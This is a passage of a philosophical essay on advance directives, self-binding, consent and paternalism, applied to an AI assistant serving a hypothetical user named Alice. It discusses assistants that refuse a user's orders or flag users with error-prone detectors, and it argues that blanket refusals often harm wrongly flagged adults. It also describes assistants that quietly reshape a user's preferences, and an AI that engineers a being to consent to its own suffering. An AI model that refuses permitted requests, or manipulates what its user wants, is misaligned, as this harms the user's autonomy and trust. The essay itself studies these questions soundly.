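The dialysis study supports part of this. Someone who refuses treatment because she expects dementia to be constant misery may be making the same mistake as the study's healthy participants. But Dworkin has a good reply if she expected to be cheerful, like Margo, and refused treatment anyway, perhaps because she didn't want her grandchildren to remember her that way. Learning how happy patients are wouldn't have changed her decision.

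In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska objects that Dworkin and Dresser both tend to assume patients like Margo have only pleasures and pains left. She argues that many people with dementia can still *value* things, which is more than wanting them. Someone who values a thing thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and her self-respect may depend on living up to it. Valuing something doesn't require a view of one's whole life. Jaworska describes an Alzheimer's patient who was proud to contribute to a scientist's research and looked down on the games at his day centre. He couldn't have organised the research himself, but with other people's help he could still live by his own values. Jaworska thinks carers should put such present values ahead of earlier ones.

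This approach would make Margo's case depend on whether she cares about her paintings or just finds painting pleasant. A carer might be able to find out by watching how she reacts when one is spoiled. The approach doesn't fully settle what to do if she only finds painting pleasant, but it does imply that what someone cares about now can still have authority even if she can't decide about antibiotics.

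### A Dutch doctor and the Supreme Court

In 2016, a Dutch doctor euthanized a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, acting on a written request more drastic than Margo's. The woman had asked for euthanasia if she had to go into a nursing home for people with dementia, but a later version of the request said she wanted it when she herself thought the time was right. By the time she entered a nursing home, she was very distressed. She often said she wanted to die, but when staff asked her about it, she sometimes said it wasn't that bad yet.

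The doctor consulted the family and two independent doctors and decided to go ahead. She put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. As the doctor was giving the lethal drug, the woman started to get up, and her family held her while the doctor finished.

A review committee found that the doctor had not taken due care, and prosecutors charged her, but a court acquitted her in 2019. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court agreed. It ruled that doctors may follow an earlier written request for euthanasia from a patient with advanced dementia who can no longer express her will. The request must cover that situation, and doctors should interpret it in light of everything known about what the patient wanted, as well as its literal wording. The patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The doctor can't go ahead if the patient's present words or behaviour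 show that her situation isn't the one she had in mind when she wrote the request.

The ruling follows Dworkin in treating the earlier request as valid after the person loses capacity. The courts accepted that the woman could no longer form a coherent wish about dying, so her "not yet" did not cancel the request. But the ruling also requires present suffering, so it wouldn't permit euthanasia for someone as contented as Margo. On that point it is closer to Dresser's view.

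Many doctors remained uneasy. More than 200 had already signed a newspaper advertisement in 2017 refusing to end the life of a patient with advanced dementia who couldn't confirm their wish. The hidden sedative is especially troubling because it took away much of the woman's ability to object. If a request gives some weight to later objections, the person carrying it out shouldn't prevent the patient from making them.

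### How long end-of-life wishes last

An earlier wish is a better guide if people rarely change it. Catherine Auriemma and colleagues (2014) reviewed the evidence in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*. In 17 of the 24 studies that reported how many patients kept the same preferences, or how many preferences stayed the same, the figure was above 70%. Seriously ill people had more stable wishes than older people in better health, and wishes to refuse a treatment were more stable than wishes to receive it.

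Chetna Malhotra and colleagues (2020) later found much more change when they interviewed 200 patients in Singapore with severe heart failure every four months for up to two years. Almost two thirds changed their minds at least once about the type of end-of-life care they wanted, and the changes went in both directions. Asking people more often gives them more chances to change their minds, or just to answer carelessly, so some of this may be noise like the inconsistent answers about kidneys.

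These patients could all still answer the question, so neither result shows what Margo would say if she could understand it. But both suggest that a document someone signs at 60, in good health, is weak evidence of what she will want at 80. Doctors or an AI that stores such wishes should ask again after a serious diagnosis, while she can still correct the document.

### Binding oneself during a mental health crisis

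People with bipolar disorder are often much better placed than Margo to write an advance request. Many have had several manic episodes, in which a person may feel wonderful, hardly sleep and spend her savings, so they know what they are writing about, and they can judge the result afterwards. In a psychiatric self-binding directive, a person asks clinicians to admit or treat her in a future episode even if she refuses at the time. The hard cases come early in an episode, when she may still argue fluently that she has never felt better.

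Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed people with bipolar disorder in the UK online about self-binding directives. Of the 565 who explained their views in writing, 82% were in favour. Most supporters said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. About 12% were against the directives, some because they thought their wishes during an episode were just as valid or that the directives would violate their human rights. People who volunteer for a survey may not be typical, but the result suggests that many patients want self-binding themselves and don't merely put up with it because doctors want it.

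Planning ahead may also reduce coercion. Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial in France with 394 people who had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a related condition and had been hospitalised against their will in the past year. Half were helped by a peer worker, someone who had experienced mental illness, to write down early signs of a relapse and the treatment they would want. Over the next year, 27% of this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the others. The trial doesn't show that binding people works, because the documents recorded preferences and didn't authorise anyone to override an objection. The benefit may have come from the planning or from the peer worker's support.

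Dutch law lets patients bind their later selves. Under the Compulsory Mental Health Act, in force since 2020, a competent patient can draw up a declaration with her clinicians that states when compulsory care should begin, what it may include and how long it may last. A judge still has to authorise the treatment. This arrangement is sensible because the patient sets the conditions and someone with no part in her care checks whether they are met.

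Patients who are overruled may not be grateful later. Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2009) interviewed 396 people in England a year after they had been admitted to hospital against their will, and only 40% thought the admission had been justified. Those patients hadn't asked in advance to be overruled, and people who had would probably be more forgiving, though it would be useful to have the same figures for them.

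### Savings accounts and gym contracts

Economists have tested self-binding on a smaller scale with *commitment devices*, which make it harder or more expensive for people to give in later. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer 710 randomly chosen current and former customers an account that locked their money until they reached a date or savings target they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so its only advantage over an ordinary one was the lock, and 28% opened one. After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers assigned to receive the offer than in the control group.

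Customers could still withdraw their locked money early if they brought a hospital bill or a death certificate for a relative, or proof that they were moving away. So they could get the money in an emergency, but not just because they wanted to buy something.

*When Commitment Fails* (2020), by Anett John, reports worse results for another savings product in the Philippines. Customers promised to pay in regular instalments and chose their own penalty for stopping. The offer raised savings on average, but 55% of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. John's best explanation is that they set penalties too low to keep themselves paying, because they knew they had a problem with self-control but underestimated it.

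Some people also choose commitment without much reason. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer, Mark Stehr, Justin Sydnor and Dmitry Taubinsky studied 1,248 members of an American gym. Members could choose between money with no conditions and a contract that paid the same amount only if they visited the gym often enough. A member who wants to keep her options open should take the unconditional money. Many chose the contract, and it made them exercise more. But the researchers also offered a contract that paid only if the member stayed below a certain number of visits, and about half of those who took the contract to exercise more also took this one.

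Some gym members accepted contracts to go less often, though hardly anyone joins a gym for that. Carrera and her colleagues think many members were choosing somewhat at random, or just agreeing to whatever they were offered. Choosing a contract had little to do with how much of a self-control problem a member had, and telling members more about such problems made them less keen on the contracts. The researchers estimate that offering the contracts made members worse off overall.

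An assistant that asks, "Shall I hold you to that?" could get many careless yeses in the same way. It should probably start with a short trial, because after it has refused Alice burgers for a week, she will know much more about whether she wants it to do so for a month. If she keeps breaking her rule and incurring the penalty, as John's savers did, the assistant should suggest changing the rule before it suggests a bigger penalty.

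### One moment of weakness

A person who can't trust her judgement tonight may not be able to trust it when she binds her later self either. This point came up in a discussion of *Devil's Offers*, a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky about John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*. In the novel, machines will alter anyone's mind on request, and nobody may force a cure on someone who regrets the change or can no longer regret it. Yudkowsky thought this world would be frightening to live in, because a single moment of weakness could ruin an otherwise sensible life. He suggested that a kind superintelligence might not offer people certain powers, and might leave them to acquire those powers by their own efforts.

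Commenters pointed out that the novel's characters can sign a "Werewolf Contract", which appoints someone to keep them away from addictions and dangerous changes to their minds, by force if necessary. One commenter, the economist James Miller, argued that this solves Yudkowsky's problem. Another added that a single moment of "weakness" is enough to approve a protection against all later ones, so it isn't clear that people who can ruin themselves in a moment are in special danger.

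Yudkowsky asked what gives a past self the right to control a later one. He imagined a Christian who signs a contract allowing the Church to convert him back if he ever loses his faith. Most people would want to forbid that contract. But Yudkowsky said this means we already have some idea of which states of mind are bad, and someone will ask why we don't forbid those directly. Miller answered that his rationality varies. Over a long enough life, there will almost certainly be an hour when he thinks much less clearly than he does today, and he could do great harm in that time.

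Miller's answer justifies protecting people from short lapses, but it doesn't support the Christian's contract, since losing one's faith after years of thought isn't a lapse. It also doesn't prevent people from making a binding request in a moment of weakness. For example, a woman who feels disgusted with herself after a large dinner might tell her assistant to limit her to 800 calories a day and ignore all complaints.

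It would help to treat making a rule as cautiously as breaking one. Another commenter proposed that people should have to want a drastic choice for hours, without changing their minds, before they can make it. Schelling had similarly suggested that the law might require people to confirm contracts two or three times, with a gap in between. He also noted that a compulsory delay works well against a self that takes control long enough to act but can't outlast the delay. An assistant could ask the woman to confirm her calorie limit on three different days, including once before breakfast. This wouldn't protect someone who feels disgusted with herself every day. In that case the rule may be part of an illness, and the assistant shouldn't help enforce it, no matter how often she confirms it.

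### Telling an assistant to hold firm

AI products make it easy to give an assistant standing instructions, and usually just as easy to drop them. In July 2025, OpenAI added a "study mode" to ChatGPT that guides students with questions and hints instead of just giving them the answer. A student can switch it off mid-conversation. An easy off switch is reasonable for a tool that many people will try out of curiosity, but it offers little help to someone who turned study mode on because she knew she would be tempted to ask for the answer.

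Making such instructions permanent would be worse. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns what he wants at the start and keeps serving those wishes. If Charlie at first approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging them after he would have started to question them. Charlie never asked to be bound, but a self-binding instruction he couldn't revoke could have the same effect.

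Letting Alice cancel her request, but only after a delay longer than a craving lasts, would avoid this problem and most of the earlier dilemma about whether she should be able to lift the block on her payment card. The table shows an instruction that she and her assistant might agree on after a week's trial.

| What the instruction settles | Alice's choice |
|---|---|
| What it covers | Fast food that she orders through the assistant after 6 p.m. |
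| What the assistant does | It refuses to place the order but doesn't touch her card. |
| How she can cancel it | She tells the assistant, and the rule ends at noon the next day. |
| Exceptions | She is ill, travelling or unable to get other food. |
| Who else can lift it | Her sister can lift it immediately. |
| When it runs out | It ends after a month unless she renews it. |

Under this rule, Alice doesn't have to convince anyone that she has really changed her mind. If she still wants to cancel her earlier request at noon, it no longer binds her. She loses some control for one evening, but she can phone the restaurant, and the assistant isn't claiming to know what she truly wants. A delay would be harder to justify if the rule covered her bank account and she needed the money that night. Gambling sites often use a similar delay when customers ask to raise their limits.

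The exceptions matter because no one can foresee everything. Schelling imagines a man who has arranged to pay a penalty if he smokes, then learns that he is dying of something else and may as well enjoy a cigarette. Under the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales, an advance refusal of treatment doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person didn't anticipate the present circumstances and that they would have affected her decision. It is also invalid if she has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. An assistant applying Alice's rule should likewise allow for circumstances she didn't foresee. If her blood sugar drops dangerously at a motorway service station where only the burger bar is open, it should order the burger even if she forgot to list that exception.

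Too many exceptions would make the rule useless, though, and Alice at nine in the evening can probably think of a reason why tonight is special. Miller's solution is to choose a guardian instead of writing a complete rule. Nobody can list in advance which restrictions she will want in every situation, but a guardian can judge each one as it arises. Alice's sister, for example, might know that a burger after a funeral is different from a burger on an ordinary Tuesday.

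A trusted judge also has drawbacks. Schelling, discussing requests to die, warns that anyone close enough to be asked is likely to have her own interests in the answer. Even in smaller matters, Alice's sister may be tired of hearing about Alice's health. She may also be asleep. The assistant is always available, but making it the judge would give it wide discretion over Alice, and the company that runs it could change how it judges with the next update. It seems better for the assistant to decide only factual exceptions, such as whether any other restaurant is open, and for Alice or her sister to decide whether the rule still makes sense.

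Alice, introduced at the beginning, made no such arrangement. She asked her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, which sounds self-binding, but nobody asked her what should happen if she tried to cancel that instruction. The assistant shouldn't now assume that she can't cancel it. It can remind her once of what she asked for and why, and if she still wants the fast food, it should order it. The next morning, it could ask whether she would like a rule that is harder to break.

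## What consent can and cannot settle

If Alice accepts a stricter rule the next morning, her assistant can rely on her consent. It no longer seems to need a theory of well-being or a guess about what she really wants. Doctors, researchers and websites have relied on consent in this way for decades and have found that it has limits.

### What a yes changes

In *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a review of a book on consent in criminal law, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd writes that consent "turns trespasses into dinner parties". A dinner guest enters someone's house as a trespasser does, but wrongs nobody because the host said yes. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, competent adults can permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights, provided they agree voluntarily and understand what they are permitting.

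Consent is valid only if the person has capacity, information and a free choice. Alice has the capacity to decide about her dinner and her data. The conditions of information and free choice are harder to apply.

People consent to an act under a particular description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, courts have used three standards for what a doctor must tell a patient: what doctors usually mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know. An assistant that knows Alice well could meet the last standard better than most doctors. When she was a vegetarian, it could have told her that a new medicine came in gelatine capsules.

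Threats make consent involuntary, but a lack of good alternatives may not. The entry describes a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining an unpleasant trial. Some people say he has no real choice, but that reasoning absurdly implies that a rich patient who will die without a drug can't validly consent to its nasty side effects. One proposed test is whether the offer itself unfairly takes options away. If Alice declines a free assistant that asks for her data in return, she is no worse off than before. An update that locks ten years of her photos until she accepts new terms takes away something she already had, so her acceptance counts for much less.

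Refusing requires less understanding than agreeing. If a competent patient turns down a safe operation because he has misunderstood the facts, and there is no time to explain, doctors still may not force it on him. Likewise, Alice has to understand what she is agreeing to before she can let an AI assistant send her medical records to an insurer, but she can refuse without reading anything about it.

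### Permitted but not good for her

Valid consent settles whether an act wrongs someone, but not whether it leaves her better off. According to the encyclopedia entry, none of the three theories of well-being implies that giving informed consent always makes a patient's life better. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may die because doctors respected his decision. Conversely, a surgeon who performs an experimental procedure on an unconscious patient without her consent has wronged her even if the procedure cures her.

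Consent may not make an act morally right. In *The Normative Force of Consent* (2024), Hurd sorts theories of consent into eight kinds. On two of them, a person who consents gives up her right to complain later, but the act may still be a serious wrong. On the other six, she gives permission, which removes the other person's duty to her, but the act may be wrong for other reasons. For instance, if Alice lets her assistant read a chat she shares with her sister, Alice has no complaint, but her sister does.

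Rees and Ichikawa argue in *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs* that a professor's predatory relationship with a student is wrong even when the student consents. Many people instead explain the wrong by saying that the student couldn't really consent. If Rees and Ichikawa are right, someone can take advantage of a person who agreed. A company whose assistant knows that a user is lonely and offers her a companion she can't afford may therefore be exploiting her, even if she understands the price and freely accepts it.

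### An assistant that does only what its user agreed to

A developer might still build an assistant on consent alone, so that it does nothing to Alice that she hasn't agreed to. Such an assistant wouldn't substitute its judgement for hers, and as long as she could change the terms, its power over her wouldn't be arbitrary in the republican sense. But the rule can't cover everything that affects her, because asking for permission also affects her and would itself need permission. The rule makes more sense if it covers only actions that would wrong her without her consent, such as sharing her records, spending her money, blocking her orders or trying to change what she wants.

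One problem with relying on consent is the number of requests people face. Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, criticises privacy law for relying on people to decide about each use of their data and then treating their consent as permission for almost anything. He argues that the harms of giving up data add up across many decisions, so people can't assess them by judging each decision separately. Alice may see no harm in sharing her calendar, purchases or location, but together they could reveal an illness she has told nobody about.

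Refusing to share personal information may not protect a person either. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014), Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum point out that a few people who disclose something about themselves can expose others who resemble them, which they call the "tyranny of the minority". Their example is the American retailer Target, which searched customers' purchase histories for signs of pregnancy. Once a shop knows what pregnant women tend to buy, it can guess that another customer is pregnant without asking her.

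People also stop reading what they are asked to approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, used to ask users by default before it ran most commands on their computers. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this alone doesn't show carelessness. But in a separate study of paid professional testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

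These figures come from the company that makes the product, which published them to explain why it was removing most of the requests. The testers also weren't working on their own files, which may have made them careless. Even so, the drop within sessions is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit, and it suggests that a person's approval means very little by the fifty-first request.

One remedy is to ask less often and about bigger decisions. When Claude Code presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them. Some of those users presumably wanted a different plan, but they had at least read the one they rejected. The encyclopedia entry supports a similar policy for medicine, where the case for thorough consent is stronger when an intervention is risky, private or controversial, or when the person carrying it out has a conflict of interest and no supervision. Alice's assistant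 could order the usual groceries without asking and save its questions for matters involving the insurer.

Anthropic chose a different remedy, an automated check that lets safe commands through and blocks risky ones. This may well protect people better than a button they press without looking. But a user who accepts it no longer decides case by case and relies instead on someone else's idea of what is risky. Solove calls this the *consent dilemma*. Consent to the use of data is often not meaningful, yet the obvious alternative is paternalism, which denies people the choice.

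In *Murky Consent* (2023), Solove proposes that doubtful consent should give a company only a weak and restricted licence, and that the law should impose duties on the company that apply whatever people clicked. This seems the best reply to the problem of numbers. If Alice hurriedly agrees that her assistant may "use health data to personalise the service", it could use her blood tests to suggest dinners but not to predict when she is most likely to buy a gym membership. Somebody still has to write those duties, so the proposal reduces paternalism rather than avoiding it.

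### Agreeing to the unknown

Even someone who reads a consent form carefully can't agree to uses that nobody has foreseen. Since 2018, American research rules have allowed scientists to ask for *broad consent* to future studies that they can't yet specify. According to the law blog Balkinization (2018), people learn only in general terms what research their information or samples may be used for and what types of institution may do it. The description must make clear to a reasonable person that they might have refused some of the studies if they had known about them. That disclosure is honest, but it falls far short of informed consent.

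"Help me live better" is at least as broad. A user who says this to an assistant may expect advice about sleep, and find a year later that she sees less of her friends because the assistant kept suggesting early nights. The natural reply is that the assistant should get specific consent before each new kind of help. It would have to ask before it went from advising her on her bedtime to advising her on her social life, and tell her what it had noticed so far.

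Consent can only be so specific, and many people would rather not make every decision. The encyclopedia entry suggests that a person can reasonably tell a doctor to decide for her until she asks to take back control. A similar arrangement would work for Alice's restaurants. It would be less suitable for an assistant that is gradually changing her friendships, because she may never notice when to take back control.

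### Who asks the question

A website that asks for consent usually profits when visitors agree, and it also designs the request. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) tested cookie notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site, varying where the notice appeared, how many choices it offered and whether one of them was highlighted or pre-selected. These details substantially affected what people did. For example, more visitors accepted tracking when they had a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately.

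*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), a more recent field experiment, randomised the design of cookie banners. With a neutral design, people accepted all cookies more than half the time, so many of them apparently don't mind being tracked, or don't mind enough to refuse. But when the banner put some options behind extra clicks, people shifted strongly towards the options that were easier to reach.

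An assistant can frame a question in far more ways than a banner can, because it can choose the words, the moment and the mood, and use arguments that have worked on Alice before. Developers can require it to give both answers equal prominence, and can test whether people answer differently when it swaps the order. If Alice's answer depends on the wording, she probably has no settled view, and the assistant should do whatever is easiest to undo. The problem is harder when the assistant sincerely believes a yes would be good for her. It may then think it is justified in phrasing the question persuasively, which would be paternalistic even if she consents.

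### When it is hard to take back a yes

Volunteers in medical trials can withdraw at any time, and the encyclopedia entry suggests that this right may protect them from domination even if they would willingly give it up. An assistant's users usually have the same right formally. But after three years, Alice's assistant may remember her passwords, remind her to take her tablets and have learned how to write to her landlord. She can still delete it, but doing so would be much harder than in the first week, so her continued use is weaker evidence that she agrees to everything it does.

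Companies can reduce this problem by letting her cancel one permission without losing the rest, and by giving her a copy of her records that a rival assistant can read. They could also have the assistant ask for her consent again after the first month, before she depends on it. None of these measures would undo the assistant's influence on her. If it has taught her to enjoy cooking or to distrust her sister, she will still feel that way after she revokes every permission.

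### Would have agreed, or agreed afterwards

Sometimes an assistant acts without asking and then appeals to a different kind of consent. Suppose a thief is using Alice's card.

| Kind of consent | What happens | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | Alice has agreed that the assistant may freeze her card if it suspects fraud. | The assistant may freeze it, if her consent was valid. |
| Hypothetical | She has said nothing about fraud and is on a plane, but she would almost certainly want the card frozen. | The assistant has a good reason to freeze it until it can reach her. |
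| Later | The assistant freezes the card without asking, though she could have answered, and she is grateful. | She drops any complaint, but hasn't shown that it was entitled to act. |

Doctors rely on hypothetical consent, often called *presumed consent*, when they treat unconscious patients. Critics call presumed consent a fiction. According to the encyclopedia entry, they are right if the doctor means that the patient has silently agreed, because people don't agree to surgery by failing to carry a card that forbids it. If the doctor means that the patient would agree if she could, that may well be true, but it is a prediction, and she still has not consented.

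A prediction can replace a person's answer only when nobody can get that answer. The entry mentions that patients may one day refuse treatments that highly reliable algorithms predict they would be glad to have had. Such a prediction would be worth telling the patient, but even an accurate one wouldn't turn her refusal into consent. Similarly, a neighbour may not borrow her car just because he correctly predicts that she won't mind.

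Later consent has a different weakness, because it is given after the decision has been made. If Alice tells the neighbour afterwards that she doesn't mind, she is forgiving him for taking the car without permission. Her reaction still gives him good reason to expect a yes if he asks next time.

### Consenting to be changed

The problem is worse when the act changes the person whose consent would justify it. Suppose the assistant that soothed Alice about her health had first asked her permission to help her worry less, and she had agreed. She would have approved both before and after, so it is hard to see who could object.

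But Alice's first yes may not cover what happened. She was probably agreeing to stop lying awake over a headache, not to stop caring about her blood sugar. If the assistant didn't know where its soothing would lead, it couldn't have told her. Her earlier approval isn't enough on its own, because it covers only the change she understood.

Later approval isn't enough either. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) distinguishes nudges that help people get what they already wanted, nudges that help with self-control, and nudges that shape the preferences people judge them by. With the third kind, people might be content with either of two opposite nudges. If the assistant had instead strengthened Alice's resolve, she might now be proud of her salads and equally grateful. Her gratitude can't show which nudge was better for her, since she could have felt it either way. In a passage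 that Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Sunstein says that people may end up "happy and possibly grateful" even if they didn't want the nudge beforehand.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem with life-changing choices. When people would be happy with whichever option they chose, asking whether they are better off by their own judgment gives no single answer. They think comparing the person's well-being in the two lives might settle the question, though the lives may be too different to compare. Making that comparison would also take us back to theories of well-being, which consent was supposed to let us avoid.

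Alice's approval before the change and her approval after it cannot validate each other. The company can say that her contentment now proves she understood what she was agreeing to, and that her earlier yes proves nobody manipulated her into contentment. This is circular, because both approvals would look the same if the assistant had described the change misleadingly and then made her like it. Requiring both is still better than accepting either alone, because it rules out changes she would have refused at the start. But the company also needs evidence that doesn't depend on her approval, such as a record of what the assistant did to her, or a blood test.

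Renewed consent helps if it comes early enough. After a month, Alice would still remember why she used to worry, and the assistant could ask whether she wants to go further. But someone can accept each small step by the standards she held after the last one and end up far from where she meant to go. So at every step the assistant should show Alice what she originally asked for, in her own words. If she decides that her old aim was silly, she can then drop it knowingly.

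Discussion of *The Elysium Proposal*, an online scheme for an AI guided by people's extrapolated wishes, includes an extreme version of the problem. A clever AI looks for a kind of mind whose inner workings would make it suffer horribly, but which believes it has a moral duty to be created. This mind, called OldSteve, would enthusiastically consent to his own creation. The AI can then create him, along with many slightly different copies, and leave them to suffer. His consent is sincere and may be fully informed, but it still seems worthless as a defence because the AI picked him for his willingness to give it.

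### A floor that no consent can lift

OldSteve's case suggests that some things may remain unacceptable even when people agree to them. The law already prevents people from giving up some rights. Mill's view that slavery contracts should not be enforced is one example, and the encyclopedia entry adds that a person may be unable to waive the right to leave a clinical trial.

Tamsin Leake and her readers discussed a more radical limit to consent in the comments on her story *everything is okay*. The story describes a utopia in which people may alter their own minds and a benevolent superintelligence called Elua looks after everyone. One reader asked about people who alter themselves into insanity and suffer terribly. The reader thought it no longer made much sense to talk about their consent.

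The reader proposed that each person choose a few trusted people, such as a partner, a mother and a best friend. If all of them agreed, they could restore a saved copy of the person's earlier mind, even if the person, now insane, objected. They might also briefly revive the earlier self to make the final decision. Leake worried that the trusted people might disagree while the person went on suffering. She also pointed out that even the earlier self is a third party, though "a very close" one. She preferred a floor, meaning a limit on how much anyone may suffer, whatever they have agreed to.

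The reader accepted her point about the earlier self and suggested letting two friends out of three decide. Unlike a fixed limit, friends can respond to changes nobody foresaw. They might also step in for someone who isn't suffering at all, like the soothed Alice, to whom Leake's floor would never apply. But that freedom also makes them more dangerous, because a family that dislikes a man's new religion could call it insanity and have his earlier self restored.

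Leake's remark about third parties also helps her case, much as Simon Beck's objection helped the middle-aged Russian. If the earlier self is a third party, it had no right to agree to agony on the changed person's behalf, and the floor protects one person from another's decision. This argument applies only to changes so drastic that we would speak of someone else. It doesn't cover a woman who signs up for a marathon and regrets it at mile 20, because she is plainly the same person.

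In practice, Leake would let people try most things and restore them from a backup if they seemed to be suffering too much. She would consider forbidding an alteration in advance only if such accidents took up too much of people's experience. A friend of hers took LSD and had a terrible time for the rest of the day. The friend is now glad to have tried it, but Leake thinks the friend would have strongly disagreed that day, so this approval has the same weakness as Ahab's thanks.

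Liberals will object to any floor. *A free Utopia*, another sketch of an ideal world, holds that death is bad only for people who don't want to die, and that what matters is that nobody dies without consenting. The same could be said of suffering. People fast, do penance, refuse pain relief in childbirth and lose toes climbing mountains, and many would be insulted by an offer of rescue. Somebody would also have to decide how much suffering is too much and watch everyone's mind closely enough to notice it. Leake's reader preferred friends to a godlike guardian partly because the reader distrusted centralised power, but would trust an Elua as good as the one in the story.

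A narrower floor would answer much of this objection. It would let people choose terrible suffering but forbid them to give up the means of leaving it. The penitent could stay as long as he liked, and the mountaineer could keep climbing. If an alteration left someone in agony and unable to ask for help, others could restore her on the same grounds that doctors have for treating an unconscious patient.

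That leaves someone who altered herself knowingly, suffers more than anyone now alive and still calmly says she wants to stay as she is. Nobody designed her to say this, whereas the AI designed OldSteve to say it. Leake's floor would require bringing her back anyway, which is hard paternalism. A consistent liberal would have to leave her as she is, perhaps forever, and could at most keep asking whether she has changed her mind.

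## Rules for setting a level of protection

Anyone who wants a minimum level of protection that people can't waive has to decide how high to set it. The same problem arises with milder measures such as warnings and refusals, because an assistant follows one policy with millions of people and often can't tell which of them need protecting.

### Help for some at little cost to the rest

Most protective measures help people who are about to make a mistake and get in the way of people who aren't. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, call a measure *asymmetrically paternalistic* if it greatly benefits the people who err and costs everyone else little or nothing. They hoped that even opponents of paternalism could accept such measures. On their test, a measure is worthwhile if

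*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *I* + Δ*π* > 0

Here *p* is the share of people who would make the mistake, *B* is the benefit to each of them, and *C* is the cost to each of the others. *I* is the cost of running the measure and Δ*π* is the change in firms' profits, both per person.

A right to cancel a doorstep sale within three days does well on this test. A buyer whom a salesman pressured into buying a vacuum cleaner can get hundreds of dollars back, and anyone who really wanted one can keep it.

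The profit term can make a useful warning look pointless. If a shopping site earns $50 from a user's mistake, a warning that prevents the mistake saves the user $50 and costs the site $50, so the net benefit is zero. Including the site's profit may be reasonable for a government that counts everyone's money equally, but an assistant that works for the user should leave it out. The company behind the assistant may be tempted to keep it in.

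The inequality doesn't require a measure to be mild, either. If *B* is large enough, a ban passes, even if it leaves the people who weren't making a mistake much worse off. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* complains that the policies proposed by Camerer's group and similar writers range "from mild to downright intrusive". Sunstein writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that George Loewenstein, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, now seems to defend coercive paternalism. Someone who accepts the inequality because the first examples are gentle should know that it may also justify harsher measures, though this doesn't make it wrong.

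The result also depends on *p*, which designers can easily get wrong. For example, the experts who predicted that payday borrowers would be far too optimistic would have set *p* much too high. To say who is making a mistake, designers also need a normative assumption about what people really want.

### What false alarms cost

An assistant could restrict only the users who seem to be in trouble, which would reduce the burden on everyone else. How well this works depends on how many users it wrongly suspects. The numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any such system.

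Suppose an assistant has a million users, and 1 in 1,000 is in acute trouble, such as being about to gamble away the rent. A detector that catches 90% of these 1,000 people and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 will flag 900 people who are in trouble and 9,990 who aren't. Only about 8% of the people it flags are in trouble, even though the detector sounds accurate.

If the assistant restricts everyone the detector flags, the total benefit is 900 × *B* and the total harm is 9,990 × *C*. The restriction does more good than harm only if the benefit to each person in trouble is more than about 11 times the harm to each wrongly flagged adult. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

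| Change | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | How many times *C* must *B* be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 9,990 | 11.1 |
| The detector catches 99% of those in trouble | 990 | 9,990 | 10.1 |
| It wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others | 900 | 999 | 1.1 |
| 1 user in 100 is in trouble | 9,000 | 9,900 | 1.1 |
| 1 user in 10,000 is in trouble | 90 | 9,999 | 111.1 |

Cutting the detector's false alarms helps far more than catching more of the people in trouble, which makes little difference. Using the detector only where trouble is common also helps a great deal, for example among people who have just made their tenth deposit of the night on a betting site.

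The calculation usually favours offering help over refusing. Suppose a refusal does 60 points of good for someone in trouble and 10 points of harm to a wrongly flagged adult, who can't do something she had every reason to do. An offer of help, such as a helpline number under the answer, does only 20 points of good but just 0.1 points of harm. With 900 people in trouble and 9,990 wrongly flagged, refusing scores 900 × 60 − 9,990 × 10 = −45,900, and offering help scores 900 × 20 − 9,990 × 0.1 = 17,001. The offer scores higher because nearly all the people who see it don't need it and can scroll past.

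Graver harm can reverse this. If everything at stake for the people in trouble were three times as serious, refusing would score 62,100 and offering help 53,001. So an assistant can offer a helpline to someone who may be gambling too much, but refuse a request from someone who may be planning an overdose, without being inconsistent.

These sums leave out how false alarms accumulate. If the detector checks every user once a week and its errors are independent, about 41% of the users who are never in trouble will trigger it at least once a year. If its errors aren't independent, the same people, such as nurses who ask about fatal doses or novelists who write about debt, will trigger it repeatedly. Some of them will learn to hide what they are doing, and then the assistant can't help them when they need it. The sums also count an unjustified refusal as an inconvenience, but a competent adult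 may have a right not to be overruled. Someone who believes in that right won't accept a refusal just because the total is positive.

### Asking for more when more is at stake

A doctor with one patient can find out whether that patient is able to decide, without relying on a detector, and can check more carefully when more is at stake. This is the idea behind the *sliding scale* of decision-making capacity, which Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended in *Deciding for Others* (1989).

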